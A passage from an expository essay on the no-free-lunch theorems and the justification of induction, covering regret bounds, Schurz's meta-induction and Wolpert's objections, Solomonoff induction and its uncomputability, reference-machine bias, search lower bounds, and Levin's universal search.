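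Dividing the regret bound by n gives √(ln K / 2n), the same expression as in the guarantee for empirical risk minimization. Unlike that guarantee, the regret bound doesn't assume that examples are drawn independently from one unchanging source. But it does require the true answer after every prediction, and it limits the average regret over the rounds played, not the loss on any particular future case.

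Some loss functions allow a much better guarantee. Suppose the loss is −ln of the probability that a forecast gave to what actually happened. A method's total loss is then −ln of the probability it gave to the whole sequence. With η = 1, the weights are those a Bayesian would compute after starting with equal confidence in every method. The mixture gives any sequence at least 1/K of the probability that the best method gives it, so its total loss exceeds the best method's by at most ln K, however long the game lasts. For ten methods, ln K is about 2.3.

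### Schurz's optimality theorem

Schurz argued in 2008 that a strategy of this kind is optimal, and he gave a stronger theorem in his 2019 book *Hume's Problem Solved*. *In Search for Optimal Methods* (Schurz 2023) restates it for exponential weights with η = √(8 ln K / (n + 1)). The rule recalculates η each round, so nobody has to know in advance how long the game will last. A method's success rate is 1 minus its average loss. On every sequence of events, the rule's success rate trails that of the best method by at most 1.77 √(ln K / n), and the gap vanishes in the long run. For ten methods and 100 rounds the bound is 0.27, two and a half times what it would be if n were known in advance.

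His 2008 version weighted each method by how far it was ahead of the combined forecast and ignored any that were behind. Sterkenburg reports that its gap is at most √(K/n) for K methods and n rounds. For 1,000 methods and 10,000 rounds, that bound is 0.32, compared with 0.047 for the later rule.

The theorem has four conditions. The pool is finite, the loss function is convex and runs from 0 to 1, and any average of permitted forecasts is also permitted. Every method in the pool must also be *accessible*, which means that the meta-inductivist knows its current forecast and its past record. The theorem places no condition on the events, so it covers worlds with clairvoyants and worlds where some methods mislead whoever relies on them.

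The third condition fails if every forecast must be a plain yes or no. One remedy is to pick an answer at random, with probabilities given by the weights. The bound then holds for the expected loss, provided the events do not depend on which answer is picked. Schurz finds that assumption unacceptable in an answer to Hume. He prefers a team of k meta-inductivists whose yes and no answers together approximate the weighted average, which lowers the team's mean success by at most a further 1/(2k). Sterkenburg thinks it simpler and more general to let one forecaster state a probability.

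Other weighting schemes share the rule's long-run guarantee, so it is not the only optimal one. But Schurz proves that it *dominates* every method that ignores the other predictors, meaning that in the long run it is never worse than such a method and is better in at least one world.

### Why the average is still a half

The no-free-lunch theorem seems to rule out such a result. Schurz (2016), in *No Free Lunch Theorem, Inductive Skepticism, and the Optimality of Meta-Induction*, called the theorem "a radicalized version of Hume's induction skepticism" and set out to show that the conflict is only apparent.

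When fair coin tosses decide the events and loss is the distance between prediction and outcome, the weighted mixture has an expected loss of 50 over 100 rounds, like every other method. If the pool consists of ten methods that in effect guess independently, the luckiest will typically make about 42 errors. The mixture's average regret is then about 8, within the bound of 10.7.

So the two results are compatible, and coin tossing shows that the regret bound is close to the best possible. As the pool and the number of rounds grow, the luckiest guesser's expected lead over n/2 approaches √(n ln K / 2). No rule can beat n/2 on average against a fair coin, so every rule has roughly that much regret on some sequence.

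Wolpert explains meta-induction's advantage by comparing methods head-to-head. His theorems equate two methods' average losses, but they do not restrict how those losses compare on individual sequences of events. For example, over 100 rounds, a mixture of "always 1" and "always 0" never loses more than 5.9 points more than "always 1" does. But if all 100 events are 0, "always 1" loses 100 and the mixture loses at most 5.9, so the mixture wins by at least 94. Averaged over all sequences, both lose 50, because the mixture's many small defeats offset its few very large wins.

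Search methods can also differ in average performance when performance depends on more than the scores they have found. In *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, Wolpert and Macready consider players that train against each other to produce a champion, which is judged by its result against its toughest opponent. Suppose strategy A has already suffered the heaviest possible defeat in practice. Its worst result is known, while an untried strategy might never lose so badly. Choosing the untried strategy is therefore at least as good in every game consistent with the practice results, and better in some.

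Wolpert says that under the usual formulations of Bayesian decision theory, a head-to-head advantage gives no one a reason to use meta-induction, and he concludes that Schurz has not solved Hume's problem. He is right about the decision theory. A Bayesian with a uniform prior is indifferent between the methods, and one with a different prior should forecast from that prior. But Hume's problem arises for someone who has no prior they can defend. For that person, a limit on how far they can fall behind the best available forecaster is worth having, though they would be choosing that standard without a mathematical proof that they must.

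Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, sees Wolpert's head-to-head account as close to his own. He argues that in the short run meta-induction achieves high success where the environment allows it and avoids severe losses where it does not, though it incurs a small regret. The two largely agree on the mathematics, but Wolpert's paper contains one error. Wolpert introduces the subject with the copying rule and claims that it has low regret whenever one of the methods it copies does. The alternating sequence is a counterexample, and Schurz notes in his reply that copying the best method is not universally optimal.

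### Cross-validation and its opposite

Wolpert also uses a construction meant to show that no meta-inductive method can guarantee success wherever success is possible. Cross-validation chooses among learning methods by holding back parts of the sample and testing each method on them. *Anti-cross-validation* chooses the method that did worst. In Wolpert's construction, both choose between a majority rule, which gives every unseen case the sample's more common label, and an anti-majority rule, which gives it the other label.

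The candidates always disagree, and the two selection procedures always pick different candidates, so exactly one procedure is right on each unseen case and their error rates add up to 1. If all cases in the world share a single label, anti-cross-validation is wrong about every unseen case. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that some other prior offsets this by giving anti-cross-validation an expected error below 1/2. Under that prior, cross-validation's expected error is above 1/2, which is worse than tossing a coin.

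Under one such prior, the first four bowls of oatmeal are tasty and all later ones are not. If the sample always consists of those four bowls, the majority rule passes every test on them, so cross-validation selects it, but it is wrong about every later bowl.

Schurz replies that the construction does not contradict his theorem, because the theorem covers only accessible methods and cross-validation has no access to anti-cross-validation. If a meta-inductive rule has access to anti-cross-validation's forecasts, the rule's success will converge to that of anti-cross-validation in any world where that method is best.

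He is right that there is no contradiction, but lack of access is only part of the reason. The anti-majority rule, which is right about every later bowl in the oatmeal world, was in the pool all along. Cross-validation rejected it after four bowls and got no feedback on later predictions that could have corrected the choice. If someone tasted each later bowl before the next prediction, a mixture of "all later bowls are tasty" and "no later bowl is tasty" would soon put nearly all its weight on the second. Wolpert's example is a fair warning against applying the regret bound to learning from a single batch of data, where nobody checks each prediction before the next is made.

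### Does the average presuppose a uniform prior?

Schurz mainly objects that the no-free-lunch theorems rest on a uniform prior over sequences of events. Wolpert calls this objection a category error, because he regards the average as only a mathematical tool. In support, he cites his theorem that averages over priors: if method A beats method B under some priors, it must do correspondingly worse than B under the others.

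Schurz answers that averaging uniformly over priors is itself using a uniform prior, over priors instead of worlds. This is correct. Expected loss under a prior is a weighted sum of the losses in individual worlds, so averaging the expected losses over many priors gives the same result as computing the expected loss under the average prior. If the averaging favours no world over another, that average prior is uniform.

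His illustration, however, does not show this. He lets p be the probability of a 1, treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and finds that the expected probability of a 1 is 1/2. For a single event, that is a uniform distribution. But if p stays the same for two events, the sequences 1, 1 and 0, 0 each have probability 1/3, while 1, 0 and 0, 1 each have probability 1/6. After one 1, the probability of another is therefore 2/3. This uniform prior on p underlies Laplace's rule of succession, which allows learning from experience. Wolpert's result requires averaging over all distributions on whole sequences, which gives each of the four sequences a probability of 1/4.

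Wolpert therefore still has to choose weights when he averages over priors. He claims that, loosely speaking, there are "as many priors" favouring A as favouring B, but comparing infinitely many priors in this way requires a weighting. Schurz is right that the uniform weighting enters there.

The two also dispute which uniform prior Schurz favours. Wolpert attributes to him a prior that is uniform over *frequencies*, like Laplace's, rather than over *patterns*, where every sequence is equally probable. He objects that statistical physics, which thousands of experiments support, rests on uniform distributions over patterns, such as the possible arrangements of spins in a magnet. Schurz denies recommending the frequency prior and says that meta-induction is not tied to any prior. He adds that the physicists' distribution describes physical systems, whereas a prior describes what a person should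 believe before having any evidence. Schurz has the stronger argument, because someone who started with equal confidence in every pattern of experimental results could not learn from thousands of experiments what to expect of the next one.

Schurz objects to what the uniform prior implies about long-run success. Under that prior, every method in a finite pool has a success rate of 1/2 in the long run, with probability one. The worlds where some method does permanently better than this have a total probability of zero, although there are uncountably many of them and they are the only worlds where intelligent prediction could help. Schurz argues that nobody should rule these worlds out in advance. This is a good reason to reject the uniform prior, but it doesn't show how likely those worlds are.

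### What the guarantee leaves open

The mixture is guaranteed only to do about as well as the best method in the pool, so if all ten methods are useless, the mixture will be too. Schurz accepts this and recommends applying meta-induction on top of one's existing methods while looking for better ones. He also holds that inaccessible methods are irrelevant, since nobody can use a forecast they cannot see. That is reasonable as advice, but it means that someone with other sources could still do better than an "optimal" method.

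The bound is weak in the short run. With ten methods, Schurz's version exceeds 1 for the first seven rounds, so it rules nothing out until the eighth. A good average also does not help someone whose first serious mistake is irreversible. Wolpert thinks the guarantees do little for actual science, because scientists rarely revise their theories and consider only a few at a time. The difficulty is the small number of rounds, since having few theories makes the bound tighter. With three theories and 20 rounds, even the version that requires knowing the number of rounds in advance allows a regret of 0.17 per round.

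Forecasters can usually see how every method in the pool would have done, but people choosing between actions often see only the result of the action they took. Schurz notes that meta-induction can handle this if part of each option's weight does not depend on its past success, so that neglected options still get tried, though this somewhat increases short-run regret.

### From methods back to events

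Schurz needs a second, empirical step to support ordinary induction. Science and everyday induction have so far predicted better than divination, astrology and other rivals, so a meta-inductivist should now favour them. He argues that this is not circular, because mathematics alone has already justified relying on track records.

Sterkenburg thinks the step achieves a lot but needs a stronger premise: science must have done so much better than its rivals that the mixture's forecast practically coincides with its own. Having the largest weight doesn't guarantee this. If each of 1,000 astrologers has a hundredth of the weight of science, together they have ten times its weight, and if they agree, they will dominate the combined forecast. Even with the stronger premise, the argument supports following science only for now, because the mixture would move towards any rival that began to do better.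 Sterkenburg still thinks this may be the closest anyone can come to justifying induction. Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, tries to extend the argument from the next predictions to general laws.

Another objection is that agreement between two methods does not transfer a justification from one to the other. A coin toss may happen to agree with careful reasoning, but nobody would call the coin justified. Schurz (2023), in *Henderson on Meta-Induction and the Problem of Induction*, concedes that the approximation condition his critic attacks is too strong, but holds that his argument needs only a much weaker one. The coin comparison also seems a little unfair, since science would get its weight in the mixture from a long record rather than one lucky match. That record cannot explain why science has done well. Schurz's argument leaves this question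 open, and Sterkenburg (2021) takes it up in *On Explaining the Success of Induction*.

Judging methods by their track records also requires deciding whose record to count. Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, asks how to distinguish object-induction from the other methods in the pool. Schurz and a co-author have suggested looking to local background facts that make particular inferences good. Bakshi answers that background facts and track records can conflict. A principle about crystals supported Marie Curie's inference that radium chloride has the same crystalline form as barium chloride, but her way of inferring had no outstanding record at the time. Sterkenburg avoids the problem by treating scientific method as a single competitor against non-scientific methods, without defining it further.

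Bakshi's second problem is harder to avoid. For any successful method, there are others with the same record that will later make different predictions. One forecaster expects emeralds to stay green, and another expects them to be "grue", and so blue after a certain date. Their records are identical up to that date. If they are the only two in the pool, the mixture gives green a probability of 1/2 on the first day their predictions differ. A day later it starts to favour the forecaster that was right, so its regret stays small, but it gave no guidance on the prediction people wanted.

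Schurz replies that people have never used grue-like methods, so these have no real track record. He also points out that a grue-like method follows one ordinary method until some date and another afterwards. A suitable version of meta-induction can track only the ordinary methods and still do nearly as well as any method that switches among them, provided that the number of switches grows more slowly than the number of rounds. This limits regret once the switches have happened, but it does not settle which of two equally successful forecasters is right about tomorrow.

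Splices also make the pool enormous, and Sterkenburg holds that a satisfactory guarantee must apply even as the pool grows. *Metainduction over Unboundedly Many Prediction Methods* (2022) extends the optimality theorem to pools whose size grows more slowly than exponentially. The limit is there because the bound on regret per round depends on (ln K)/n, which shrinks to zero only if ln K grows more slowly than n.

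A mixture can include infinitely many methods from the start if their starting weights are unequal, say 1/2 for the first on a list, 1/4 for the second, 1/8 for the third and so on. When the loss is −ln of the probability given to what happened, the mixture's regret relative to a method with starting weight w is at most ln(1/w). This bound is 0.7 for the first method and 13.9 for the twentieth, no matter how many rounds follow. But the order of the list is an inductive bias. While "green" and "grue" have equally good records, their order determines whether the mixture favours green or blue.

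## Prediction with all computer programs as candidates

A mixture of infinitely many methods needs a list of them and a starting weight for each. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed listing every computer program and giving shorter programs more weight. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, say this arguably solves the problem of formalizing optimal inductive inference. The guarantee behind that claim is easy to prove. But no computer can run the method exactly, and it still depends on a choice much like whether to list "green" or "grue" first.

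### A mixture of every program

A program is a string of 0s and 1s. Suppose someone writes one by tossing a fair coin for each bit. A particular 10-bit program has probability 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, and a particular 100-bit program has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. (Each program must mark its own end, or these probabilities could add up to more than 1.) The *universal distribution* M gives each sequence x the probability that a computer programmed in this way prints something beginning with x. A million 0s in a row are fairly probable, because a short program prints them. A typical record of a million coin tosses is extremely improbable, because no program much shorter than the record prints it.

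*Solomonoff induction* forecasts the next digit from M. After the sequence x, the probability of a 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1. This is the same as mixing all programs by their track records, because

M(x) = Σ wᵢ νᵢ(x),

where νᵢ(x) is the probability that program i gives to x, and its starting weight wᵢ is 2 to the power of minus its length in bits.

No term in the sum is negative, so M(x) is at least wᵢνᵢ(x) for every program i. As with a finite pool, taking logarithms gives a bound on regret under log loss. In base 2, which measures loss in bits, the regret against program i is at most log₂(1/wᵢ), which is the program's length. If a program is 100 bits long, M's total loss exceeds the program's by at most 100 bits, however long the data are. Over a million digits, that averages at most 0.0001 bits per digit.

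A forecaster loses one bit when it gives a probability of 1/2 to what happens, and more when the probability is lower. So if some 100-bit program prints the sequence exactly, Solomonoff induction can give the correct digit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 100 times. The guarantee is much weaker against long programs, because a program with a billion bits of facts in its code may lose a billion fewer bits than Solomonoff induction.

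The no-free-lunch average still applies. Over all sequences of n binary digits, counted equally, no forecaster has a lower average log loss than one that always assigns probability 1/2 to each digit, which loses n bits. Solomonoff induction never loses more than a constant number of bits beyond that, because a short program can imitate coin tossing. It can lose at least 10 bits fewer than that forecaster on at most one sequence in 1,024, because the probabilities M assigns to all the sequences sum to at most 1. Using Solomonoff induction amounts to betting that the data will be among those few sequences.

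### Why no computer can run it

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. He was criticizing Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. Sterkenburg (2026) gives a short version of the proof in *Solomonoff Induction*. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by computing its forecast before each digit and then choosing a digit to which it gave a probability of 1/2 or less. The predictor loses at least one bit on every digit. But this procedure is itself computable, so some other program can generate the same sequence and predict it with no loss.

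It is easy to construct a sequence that Laplace's rule of succession predicts badly. Before any data, the rule gives 0 and 1 equal probability, so let the first digit be 0. The rule then gives 1 a probability of 1/3, so let the second digit be 1. Both probabilities are now 1/2 again, and the third digit can be 0. Continuing this way produces 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever. The pattern is obvious, but the rule never gives the next digit a probability above 1/2.

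Adding "alternate" to a mixture that includes Laplace's rule produces another computable predictor, and there is a sequence that this one predicts badly too. A mixture of *all* computable predictors therefore cannot itself be computable. The obstacle is the halting problem, since no program can reliably distinguish programs that keep producing forecasts from those that get stuck.

Solomonoff's approach, which Leonid Levin later made rigorous, avoids the sorting by admitting the programs that get stuck. A computer can then approximate M(x) from below by running more and more programs and adding up the weights of those that print x. But a forecast is a ratio of two such numbers. As both approximations increase, the ratio may rise or fall, and nobody can tell how close it is to its final value. Sterkenburg points out that anyone using the method must decide when to stop. If a computable rule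 makes that decision, the result is a computable predictor, to which Putnam's argument applies. Otherwise, no computer can carry out the method.

Sterkenburg concludes that no universal prediction method exists. He thinks it is as fair to describe Solomonoff induction as not fully achieving either coverage of every computable pattern or computability as it is to call it a good compromise between the two. Belot also finds the achievement less impressive than it first appears, because the forecasts are much harder to compute than M.

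Belot's result that failure is much more common than success also covers Solomonoff induction if it is required to predict the digit to which it assigns the higher probability. Belot also considers an easier standard, which allows mistakes to continue forever as long as their share of all predictions shrinks to zero. Under this standard, every predictor succeeds on uncountably many sequences and fails on uncountably many, so counting sequences no longer shows that failure is more common.

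In one game, two players take turns adding blocks of digits to a sequence, and the second player wins if the predictor fails on the finished sequence. The second player can always win by doubling the sequence's length on each turn with digits that the predictor gets wrong. At least half the predictions are then wrong at the end of each of these turns, so the share of mistakes never shrinks to zero. The sequences on which the predictor succeeds therefore form a *meagre* set, meaning one that the second player can always keep the finished sequence out of. Mathematicians regard the members of a meagre set as extremely rare. If the predictor is computable, a computer can carry out the winning strategy, and Belot uses this to show that failure also predominates among computable sequences.

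These theorems use no probability distribution over sequences, so rejecting a uniform prior does not avoid their conclusions. Most of them rely on a topology, a convention about which sequences count as close to each other. Belot thinks the usual convention is well motivated for sequences, but he is less sure about the corresponding one for predictors that have to learn probabilities.

### The choice of computer

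The length of a program depends on the language, or equivalently on the computer that runs it. A program for one computer will run on another if a translator precedes it, so switching computers lengthens any program by at most the length of the translator. This is the *invariance theorem*. With a translator of 1,000 bits, the bound of 100 bits becomes 1,100. The extra 1,000 bits hardly matter over a billion digits, but over the first 500 digits the bound guarantees nothing, because giving each digit even odds would lose only 500 bits.

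The choice can even reverse a forecast. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that one can mix any permitted forecaster into a universal distribution, with any weight below 1, and get another universal distribution. This makes prejudices easy to build in. Let 0 stand for a green emerald and 1 for a blue one, and consider two mixtures:

- P gives a weight of 0.999 to a forecaster that is certain every emerald is green, and 0.001 to M.
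- Q gives a weight of 0.999 to a forecaster that is certain the first 1,000 emeralds are green and the rest blue, and 0.001 to M.

After 1,000 green emeralds, P assigns a probability of at least 0.999 to the next one being green, and Q assigns at least 0.999 to blue. Both are universal and have the long-run guarantee. If the next emerald is green, Q drops the refuted forecaster and makes the same predictions as M from then on. Q's total loss never exceeds M's by more than log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits.

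An agent that chooses actions can suffer more lasting harm than a predictor, because it sees only the results of what it did, while a predictor sees the right answer whatever it forecast. Most of Leike and Hutter's paper is about AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined by combining Solomonoff induction with the maximization of expected reward. They construct a universal distribution under which any departure from a given policy will probably lead to zero reward forever. As long as AIXI expects a modest reward from the policy, it follows the policy and never discovers that departing from it would not have this result. In a task that rewards each correctly predicted digit, such a distribution can cause AIXI to predict only one digit in three correctly, which is worse than random guessing. Extra exploration reduces the problem, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also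 notes.

It would help if one computer were the natural choice. Leike and Hutter report that Markus Müller tried to find one by looking for a stable distribution over computers based on how easily they simulate each other, but no such distribution exists. Another idea is to allow only computers that have a short translator to and from some reference computer, but then we still have to choose the reference computer.

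Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity has much to do with the guarantee. The proof requires every program to have some positive weight, but it doesn't require shorter programs to have more. Every computable choice of positive weights gives the universal distribution of some computer. Any probability can also be treated as a code length, since a probability of 2⁻¹⁰ is equivalent to a 10-bit code. A believer in grue can therefore call "grue" simple. Sterkenburg is right that the theorem doesn't support Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. A reason to prefer some weights to others has to come from outside the theorem.

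### Two rules modulo 19

In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Aram Ebtekar, Marcus Hutter and Danica Sutherland agree that "simplicity" can stand for almost any preference, and they look for something better. Their main example uses arithmetic modulo 19, in which the numbers run from 0 to 18 and then start again at 0, like the hours on a clock. An unknown rule f assigns one of these 19 numbers to each of them. Given that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, the task is to predict f(0).

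Two rules that fit are

f₁(x) = x and f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11).

The first rule predicts 0, and the second predicts −352, which is 9 modulo 19. There are 19¹⁶ rules (about 288 quintillion) that fit the three observations, and the same number of them predict each possible value of f(0).

A smaller class of rules carries less risk of fitting the sample by luck, but class size gives no reason to prefer f₁ to f₂. f₁ belongs to a class of only 361 rules, those of the form a₁x + a₀, whereas there are 130,321 rules if squares and cubes are allowed. f₂ also belongs to a class of 361, the rules of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, so the guarantee for empirical risk minimization, which depends on the size of the class, is the same for both. The second class looks like cheating because someone picked its first two terms after seeing the data, but if both classes had been candidates from the start,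 learning theory would have given no reason to prefer the first.

Experience with earlier problems is not enough by itself either, because predicting the next rule from past rules is another learning problem, and the same counting applies to it. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy version of evolution. Each creature is born with one rule, is given one number a day, and survives only if its rule gives the right answer. Suppose the right answer is always the number itself, and the numbers on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11. If all rules were equally common at the start, only one in 19 of the survivors will get through the fourth day. Selection produces creatures that generalize only if rules like f₁ were already more common in the original population.

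### Accessibility instead of simplicity

Ebtekar and colleagues propose to favour what is *accessible*, meaning what a learner can reach with a short pointer given everything it already has. Someone who owns a copy of *Hamlet* can point to the text with its title. Someone with an internet connection needs a short command, and someone with neither needs the whole play. They define a learner's *information vantage point* as all the information it already has. Formally, this is a computer with an extra tape, q, that any program can read. The tape might hold a snapshot of the World Wide Web. Solomonoff induction then weights programs by their length on that computer, so a huge program counts as short if a few words can locate it on the tape.

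This gives a reason to prefer f₁. It is easy to write a program that selects f₁ given only f(4) = 4. From an ordinary vantage point, a program would need either all three values or equivalent information already in its code to select f₂.

The idea comes from Schurz, whose optimality theorem also covers only accessible methods. Ebtekar and colleagues make it precise with a regret bound. Let p be the code of a rival predictor and x the data. Write L(q) for the loss of Solomonoff induction on x with tape q, and L(p, q) for its loss when it can also read p. The information that p holds about x is defined as the saving,

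I(p : x) = L(q) − L(p, q).

Their Theorem 3 implies that

L(q) − (the rival's loss on x) ≤ I(p : x) + c,

where c depends only on the underlying computer, not on the tape, the rival or the data. To see why, suppose that Solomonoff induction can read p. A short program can then run the rival, so L(p, q) is at most a constant more than the rival's loss. Substituting this into the definition gives the bound.

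So a rival can win by a wide margin only if its code already contains information about the data, such as next year's sports results. A short learning procedure attached to an enormous file of random numbers could not win by a wide margin, although the older bound, based on the length of the code, would have allowed it to win by any amount.

That proof rests mostly on how information is defined, so much of the substance is in a second theorem, about where such code could come from. If a short procedure writes the rival's code, using any number of coin tosses, the code holds on average at most about as much information about x as the procedure has bits. A programmer who has no information about the data cannot put any into the code, except by luck. Applying this to people assumes that a programmer's thinking is computable.

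Ebtekar and colleagues concede that Solomonoff induction may still predict badly. They claim only that no realistic alternative will do substantially better, and an advantage of c bits can't count as substantial. In the modulo 19 example, guessing f(0) at random gives a log loss of log₂ 19, or about 4.2 bits. Even if c is only 5 bits, Solomonoff induction could do worse than a random guess without contradicting the theorem. Accessibility explains why people prefer f₁, but the theorem doesn't establish that 0 is a better prediction than 9.

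The arrangement of the tape also introduces a bias. Jorge Luis Borges imagined a library containing every possible 410-page book. Such a library is useless as a vantage point, because directions to the right book would be as long as the book itself, unless the librarians have put some books on display. The choice of computer now depends largely on what the learner has and how it is organized. This is better than an arbitrary choice, but learners with different information can still reach opposite conclusions.

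Solomonoff induction's predictions also depend on whether past data sit on the tape as background or form part of the sequence being predicted. Suppose a long run of 0s has occurred. If Solomonoff induction has been predicting the run from the start, the probability it assigns to a 1 approaches zero as the run grows. If the run is only background on the tape and prediction starts afresh, that probability stays above a fixed minimum however long the run was. Starting afresh provides a separate guarantee for each new task, but the losses each guarantee permits add up over many tasks.

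### Log loss and computing time

The theorem applies only to log loss, which rewards hedging. If Solomonoff induction has to answer 0 or 1, some sequence makes its every answer wrong, as is true of any deterministic rule. Either "always 0" or "always 1" does far better on that sequence, and both are very short programs that contain almost no information about it, so the bound fails. No computer could generate this sequence, and Ebtekar and colleagues doubt that anything like it would arise naturally.

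Leaving out computing time is more serious. The obvious way to approximate Solomonoff induction is to run all programs in parallel and give each n-bit program a share of 2⁻ⁿ of the time. A 100-bit program then runs 2¹⁰⁰ times more slowly than it would alone. A forecast that would take it a microsecond alone takes about 40 quadrillion years, roughly three million times the age of the universe.

Supporters still regard Solomonoff induction as a gold standard that practical methods should approximate. Sterkenburg objects that every computable predictor approximates it on some suitably chosen computer, and that all such approximations lack its guarantee of eventually learning every computable pattern. The advice to approximate it then amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible. He would prefer researchers to work out their method's bias and which data it suits. The vantage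 point resolves part of this objection, because the learner's information limits the choice of computer. But it provides no way to rank two approximations with the same information and the same limited time.

The measure of information has a related gap, because it counts anything a learner could compute from what it already has as known, however long the computation would take. Ebtekar and colleagues remark that, with unlimited computation, perhaps even Plato could have discovered the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. By their measure, code that spares a learner such a search may hold almost no new information, even though it can determine whether a learner with limited time succeeds.

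## How far one search method can serve many problems

Solomonoff induction predicts any sequence nearly as well as any short program does. The matching result for search would be a single method that finds the best option nearly as fast as any rival, whatever the objective function. No such method exists for black-box search, and assuming that simple functions are far more likely than complicated ones doesn't help much. If a computer can check proposed solutions quickly, a method with a similar guarantee exists, but the guarantee allows an enormous slowdown.

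### Simple functions that are hard to search

Everitt and colleagues replace the uniform average over functions with the universal distribution, which gives each function a probability proportional to 2⁻ᴷ. Here K is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the function's table of scores when given the options and the possible scores.

Under this distribution, some search methods beat others. Consider the functions that score 1 at a single option and 0 everywhere else. If the 1 is at the first option, a short program prints the table, and its length doesn't grow with the number of options, N. But there are N such functions and not enough short programs for all of them, so at least one needs a program of about log₂ N − 1 bits, which is 19 bits for a million options. When N is large enough, these rearrangements of the same scores therefore have unequal probabilities. This means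 the distribution is not block uniform, so the methods' averages cannot all be equal. Everitt and colleagues prove that methods also differ in the number of evaluations they need to find the maximum, which is the measure people usually care about.

To lower the average number of tries it needs to find the best option, a method may have to react to what it finds. Suppose the scores of options A, B and C are equally likely to be (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1) or (3, 1, 2). Each option is best in a third of the cases, so any fixed order takes two tries on average to reach the 3. A method that tries A first can use A's score to work out where the 3 is and try that option next, which lowers the average to 5/3 tries.

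This advantage is limited, because the expected number of evaluations grows at least in proportion to N for every computable method. The proof resembles Putnam's argument against computable predictors. A program can simulate the method on every possible function and print one on which the method finds the maximum last. The program consists of the method's code and some fixed instructions, so its length does not depend on N. The function it prints therefore has at least some fixed positive probability c. The method needs all N evaluations on that function, so the expected number is at least cN.

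That function is tailored to one method, but there is also a family of functions on which every method is slow. These are the *needle-in-a-haystack* functions, which are 1 at a single position and 0 everywhere else. Describing one requires only its type and the position of the needle, which for a million options takes about 20 bits plus a constant. A typical two-valued function on the same options takes about a million bits. Because needle functions are so simple, the universal distribution gives them a lot of weight. A score of 0 rules out only one position, so if all N positions are equally likely, every method needs (N + 1)/2 evaluations on average, or 500,000.5 for a million options. The universal distribution gives each needle function at least a fixed fraction of the probability it would have under that uniform choice, so the expected number of evaluations again grows in proportion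 to N, even for methods that no computer could run.

The same functions are easy to *predict*. Suppose a forecaster goes through the million options in order, predicting each score before seeing it. A forecaster who always predicts 0 is wrong exactly once. Solomonoff induction loses at most about 20 bits, plus a constant, over all million options, because a program of that length can print the whole table of scores. A forecaster can miss one score and still do well overall, but that score belongs to the option the searcher is trying to find.

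Everitt and colleagues mention two further differences. A searcher has to choose between trying the option that looks best and trying a more informative one, and in a finite space it has less time to benefit from a good model once it has one. They conclude that simplicity alone does not measure how hard a function is to optimize. They would like a better criterion but are unsure what it would look like.

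These results don't restrict practical search much, because the constants may be tiny. For a method whose code is 100 bits long, c is on the order of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. With a million options, the bound guarantees only that the search will take more than about 10⁻²⁴ evaluations, and any search takes at least one. The bound becomes informative only when there are more than about 10³⁰ options. It also allows one method to be vastly faster than another.

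Researchers who design optimization methods mostly avoid the issue by studying narrower classes of problems. *From Performance to Understanding* (2025) recommends this and cites continuous functions as a clear case where the no-free-lunch theorem does not apply. Everitt and colleagues are more cautious, noting that free lunches may or may not appear in continuous spaces, depending on how one extends the theorem to them.

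### Reading the problem

If the objective function is a program containing the line "return 1 if x = 483,920", anyone who can read the program can find the input that scores 1 without evaluating the function. The no-free-lunch theorem does not cover this case because the searcher has information besides the scores.

How much it helps in general to read a function's description is an open question. *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* (Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues, 2017) considers functions with n yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. To find out whether any input gives "yes", a black-box searcher needs a number of evaluations proportional to 2ⁿ, or to 2 to the power of n/2 on a quantum computer. For 40 inputs, 2ⁿ is about a trillion. If the searcher also gets the circuit that computes the function, the task becomes a problem called Circuit-SAT, and nobody has proved that solving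 it must take anywhere near that many steps.

Even when anyone can read a circuit, it can be hard to find an input that makes it answer "yes". For example, it is easy to design a circuit that multiplies two whole numbers greater than 1 and answers "yes" if the product is a particular 600-digit number, but no published method can quickly extract the factors from it on an ordinary computer. Perhaps having a circuit is seldom much more useful than being able to evaluate it. The Black-Box Hypothesis is a precise version of this idea. It states that if a computer can efficiently decide some property of a function from its circuit, it can also do so by evaluating the function, knowing only the circuit's size. A proof of the hypothesis would settle the question of P versus NP by showing that some problems with easily checked solutions cannot be solved efficiently. Impagliazzo and colleagues conjecture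 that the hypothesis is false if and only if Circuit-SAT has a fairly efficient algorithm.

Knowing even part of a problem's structure can make search much faster. *Efficient Hill-Climber for Multi-Objective Pseudo-Boolean Optimization* (2016) deals with scores that are sums of many small terms, each depending on only a few yes-or-no variables. Changing one variable affects only the terms that contain it, so a program that knows which terms those are needn't recalculate the rest. If each variable appears in only a limited number of terms, the time needed to find an improving change doesn't depend on the total number of variables. With 10,000 variables, there are about 167 billion ways to change up to three of them, yet in the experiments such a move took hundreds of microseconds on average. The program can still get stuck at an option that is better than all its neighbours but not the best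 overall.

### Levin's universal search

Leonid Levin found a search method that exploits whatever structure a problem has without needing a description of that structure. It works on problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly, such as factoring, where the check is multiplication, and proving theorems when a computer can check the proof. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, Levin recalls that his teacher Andrei Kolmogorov thought the idea too abstract. Kolmogorov agreed to let him include it in 1972, when Levin was in trouble with the Soviet authorities and hurrying to publish his results while he still could.

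*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes the method as dividing computing time among all programs, with a share of 2⁻ˡ for a program of length l bits. The obvious approximation to Solomonoff induction divides time in the same way, but only the method tests every answer a program prints and stops as soon as one passes.

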